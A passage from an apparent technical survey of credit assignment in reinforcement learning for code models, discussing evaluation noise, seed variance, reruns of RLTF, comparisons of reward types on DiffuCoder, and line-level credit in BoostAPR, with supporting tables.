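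This is too pessimistic, partly because some of the noise can be reduced. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the noise into *prediction noise*, which comes from randomly sampling answers, and *data noise*, which comes from the choice of problems. Averaging many answers per problem reduces only the prediction noise. The EGCA score probably includes some averaging, because 82.1% is not a whole number of problems out of 164.

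The other reason is that both models face the same problems. A hard problem is usually hard for both, so its difficulty cancels when the comparison goes problem by problem. Only the problems on which the models disagree count. If the finer method alone solves $b$ problems and the baseline alone solves $c$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose each model writes one program per HumanEval problem and the finer method solves five more problems overall. How convincing that is depends on how often the two disagree:

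| Solved only by the finer method | Solved only by the baseline | Standard error | Chance of a split this uneven if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1.3 points | 6% |
| 8 | 3 | 2.0 points | 23% |
| 20 | 15 | 3.6 points | 50% |

Even in the most favourable case, where the finer method solves every problem the baseline does and five more, the result just misses the usual 5% significance threshold. The EGCA paper doesn't give results for individual problems, so we can't tell which row is closest to the actual results.

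A larger benchmark helps a great deal. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of $\Delta$ at the 5% threshold, a paired test needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,d}{\Delta^2}$$

problems, where $d$ is the share on which the models disagree. If they disagree on 10%, a gain of 3 points takes about 870 problems and a gain of 1.5 points about 3,500. The 5,000 test problems of APPS would be enough for either. HumanEval isn't enough for either.

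### Training the same method twice

A paired test that finds a difference between two trained models is not enough to show that the training methods differ, because a second run of the same method also produces a different model. The random seed affects which programs the policy samples and often the order of the problems, and small early differences can grow during training.

*Where and What to Reward?* ran one method twice, and the two runs differed by 4.0 points on one benchmark and by at most 2.1 on the others. A gap of 2.1 points between two runs suggests a standard deviation of about 1.5. If that held for a coding experiment, the difference between two methods would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points with one run of each, 1.2 with three and 0.9 with five. Testing the same models more would not reduce this variation between runs.

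*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured the variance between fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed. This variance was about twice the sampling variance behind the usual error bar, so an error bar that included both would be about 1.7 times as wide.

Variation between runs can reverse the result of a comparison between reward designs, as an example from outside coding shows. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how far a model's actions depend on its stated reasoning. Three runs with an accuracy reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and three with a faithfulness reward gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. With only one run per reward, either reward could have come out ahead.

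Repeated runs do sometimes give a clear result. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compared three rewards for a 0.8-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search tool, using three seeds for each reward. Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results with every seed, even when the model was scored on exact matches. The other two rewards gave partial credit, and their order changed from seed to seed, so the paper doesn't rank them.

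Some studies of reinforcement learning for code already repeat their training runs. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model five times in each configuration and scored it on 594 validation problems. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used several seeds to measure how much wrong rewards harm an 8-billion-parameter model's performance on MBPP. With error rates of up to 20%, the average score stayed within one point of the score with clean rewards. Their confidence intervals include larger losses, so they don't claim that 20% is safe in general.

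If corrupting a fifth of the rewards changes the average by less than a point, assigning credit more accurately may not change it by much more, and a single run would be unlikely to reveal the difference.

Repeated training is still uncommon. Zhang checked 42 papers on credit assignment, covering reasoning and agents as well as code. Forty compared their method with a corresponding whole-attempt baseline, but only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget. Ten papers repeated the training, and seven repeated only the evaluation. Half of the 42 gave no measure of uncertainty. The papers are not a random sample, so the shares may differ in the wider literature.

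Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide one of the better examples in *BoostAPR*, a study of program repair. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model three times with a whole-patch reward and three times with credit for individual edited lines. The scores varied by only 0.3 and 0.5 points between runs, far less than the 1.5 assumed above. Noise evidently depends on the set-up, so each study has to measure it.

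### The main comparisons side by side

| Finer method | Headline gain | Training runs | What only the finer version has | Same information, coarser placement? | Random-place control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLTF's line penalty, 0.77 billion parameters (Liu and colleagues) | +0.04 on APPS | One reported | Error type and line; a larger total penalty | No | No |
| StepCoder's mask, 6.7 billion (Dou and colleagues) | +2.9 on APPS+ | One reported | A record of which lines ran | No | No |
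| EGCA, 6.7 billion (*Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*) | +3.1 on HumanEval | One reported | Reference solution, constraints, debugger model, 18% more time | Unclear | Yes |
| Process reward model, 7 billion (Dai and colleagues) | +2.6 on LiveCodeBench | One reported | A reward model trained on extra completions | No | No |
| SDPO, 8 billion (Hübotter and colleagues) | +7.6 on LiveCodeBench | Three | Error text or a correct program from the group | Yes | No |
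| BoostAPR, 32 billion (Li and colleagues) | +2.4 on SWE-bench Verified | Three | A second reward model, trained partly on tracebacks | Partly | No |

The gains can't be ranked because the models, benchmarks and baselines all differ. Zhang removed a table of reported gains from the survey for this reason.

The better studies each lack something that another has. SDPO's experiments separate the effect of information from that of placement, but they measure progress on problems the model was trained on. EGCA includes a random-placement control but reports only one run. BoostAPR has repeated runs and a large benchmark, but no random-placement control. A single study could combine these strengths using existing techniques.

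The baselines deserve as much suspicion as the methods. SDPO's lead shrank in some reruns mainly because GRPO did better.

RLTF's comparison with PPOCoder has a different weakness. RLTF leads at pass@1 on APPS only after an adjustment to PPOCoder's score. PPOCoder's own paper reports 1.74%, higher than RLTF's 1.45%. Liu and colleagues could not rerun PPOCoder on APPS because its code and models for that benchmark were not public, so they scaled its score down to 1.32%, using their own measurement of *CodeRL* as the reference. They report both figures and explain the scaling.

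### RLTF in other hands

Two groups later reran RLTF and ordinary PPO on the same 6.7-billion-parameter model with the same training set, APPS+. Their pass@1 scores, in per cent, were:

| Training | APPS+ (Dou and colleagues) | HumanEval (Dou and colleagues) | HumanEval (EGCA paper) | MBPP (Dou and colleagues) | MBPP (EGCA paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 78.0 | 78.6 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
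| Imitation of solutions | 29.8 | 55.5 | 71.9 | 54.8 | 60.3 |
| PPO | 31.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 65.0 | 65.6 |
| RLTF | 32.7 | 76.8 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 64.5 |

Dou and colleagues found RLTF one point ahead of PPO on APPS+ but behind it on HumanEval. In the later EGCA paper, RLTF is level with PPO on HumanEval and about a point behind on MBPP. The ranking therefore depends at least as much on the benchmark as on who ran the experiment.

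These differences are too small to settle the question. RLTF's lead on APPS+ is about 18 of 1,840 problems, which is less than the standard error of 1.5 points for an unpaired comparison. On HumanEval it trails by 1.2 points, or two problems. RLTF may help only on problems like those used in training, but noise explains the pattern just as well.

The other two rows are more worrying. The untrained model is the same in both papers, yet its MBPP scores differ by 1.2 points, which is most of EGCA's reported gain on that benchmark. For imitation, both papers list the same learning rate, number of epochs and batch size, but their HumanEval scores differ by 16.4 points. Something in the data handling, prompts or evaluation must differ. A gain therefore means little unless one team measured both scores with the same software, rather than copying the baseline from an earlier paper.

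### Comparing kinds of reward

Other recent studies vary what the reward measures while still giving one number to the whole program. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, compared five such rewards on *diffusion language models*, which write a program by repeatedly refining a draft with many gaps instead of adding one token at a time. They call a problem solved only if three sampled programs all pass its tests. The results for a model called DiffuCoder, in per cent, were:

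| Reward | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 |
| Code in the right format | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 |
| Valid syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 |
| Score from a static checker | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 |
| Similarity to a reference solution | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 |

A static checker reads code without running it and looks for problems such as undefined names, unreachable lines and poor style. It did better than the tests on all three benchmarks, by 13.2 points on HumanEval and about one point on each of the other two. It also cut the time per rollout by 9.4%.

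This result is strange because a checker of this kind would probably rate the correct, silent and crashing versions of `best_window` the same, since all three are tidy, legal Python. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the model passed the tests so rarely at the start that the test reward stayed near zero, while the checker still gave different scores to different failed programs.

In the second row of the table, rewarding the model merely for putting its code where the software can find it raised the HumanEval score by 11.3 points, so much of the checker's gain on that benchmark may have little to do with finding defects. The scoring rule also requires all three attempts to be right, so a reward that only makes the output more consistent can look like a large improvement. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time gets all three attempts right 51% of the time, and one that solves it 90%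 of the time does so 73% of the time.

The checker's benefits were smaller with a second model, Dream-Coder, and varied by benchmark. Similarity to a reference worked better on easier training problems, while static checking worked better on harder ones.

Masud and colleagues would start from the tests in most of these cases. Their survey concludes that the right reward depends on whether the task has a reliable check that is easy to run, whether anything can judge unfinished work, and how many goals compete. For writing complete programs, that means using test results. For code completion, where the fragment often can't run, similarity to the real code may be the best signal available. The DiffuCoder experiment shows that this advice reaches its limit when a model almost never passes the tests.

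Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues do place rewards on particular tokens. Their system penalises tokens that break Python's grammar and links warnings from a code checker to the text that caused them. For test results, which have no location, it spreads the reward evenly over the code. In a second experiment they trained the same base model to write programs for a simulated robot and tested it on 80 tasks:

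| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Python error | 77 | 11 |
| Action impossible in the simulator | 3 | 28 |
| Program ran but did not complete the task | 0 | 27 |
| Success | 0 | 14 |

A fair test needs this kind of breakdown. Training removed 66 Python errors but produced only 14 successes, and most of the repaired programs went on to fail at a later stage. However, the experiment lacks a baseline trained with whole-program rewards. The only other model of the same size in the comparison is the untrained one, and any competent reinforcement learning might have removed many of those errors. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues say that the contribution of the token-level rewards still needs testing.

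### Models above 30 billion parameters

Direct comparisons on large models are rare, and BoostAPR offers the best one. Its model writes a *patch*, a list of lines to delete and add, to fix a bug in an existing repository. One reward model scores the whole patch. A second divides that score among the edited lines, without changing the total, and gives nothing to file headers or unchanged lines.

The second model learns from test runs. If a patch passes, all its edits count as good. If it fails, the edits that appear in the traceback usually count as bad. Human reviewers agreed with 82% of the labels taken directly from tracebacks, but with only 64% of those based on cruder rules. The gain was 3.6 points where the traceback evidence was strong and 1.1 points where it was weaker.

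Li and colleagues also divided the score in other ways. They trained on Python only, so Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs, tests whether the skill carries over to another language:

| How the system assigns the score | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-patch reward | 38.3% | 19.2% |
| Evenly over all tokens | 37.6% | 17.8% |
| By block of the patch | 39.1% | 21.3% |
| By statement | 40.3% | 22.1% |
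| By group of edited lines | 40.7% | 24.8% |

The model solved about 12 more of the 500 Python problems in SWE-bench Verified when trained with line-level credit than with the whole-patch reward. A paired test over the three runs estimated this gain at 1.2 to 3.6 percentage points. On Defects4J, it fixed about 47 more of 835 bugs with line-level credit. These are the most reliable gains in the comparison, but they are modest compared with the 14.9 points that training with the whole-patch reward had already added on SWE-bench Verified.

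It is less clear that the gain comes from finding the right lines, because none of the five versions spreads the score evenly over only the edited lines. Part of the improvement might come just from leaving out headers and unchanged code, much as StepCoder's mask leaves out code that never ran.

Barnes's experiment with a 120-billion-parameter model also compared token-level self-distillation with GRPO, but only for a few updates on five tasks. For models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, there seems to be no published comparison of whole-program and line-level rewards. Cognition's account of SWE-2, which has trillions of parameters, describes a reward for the whole rollout and doesn't mention testing a finer one.
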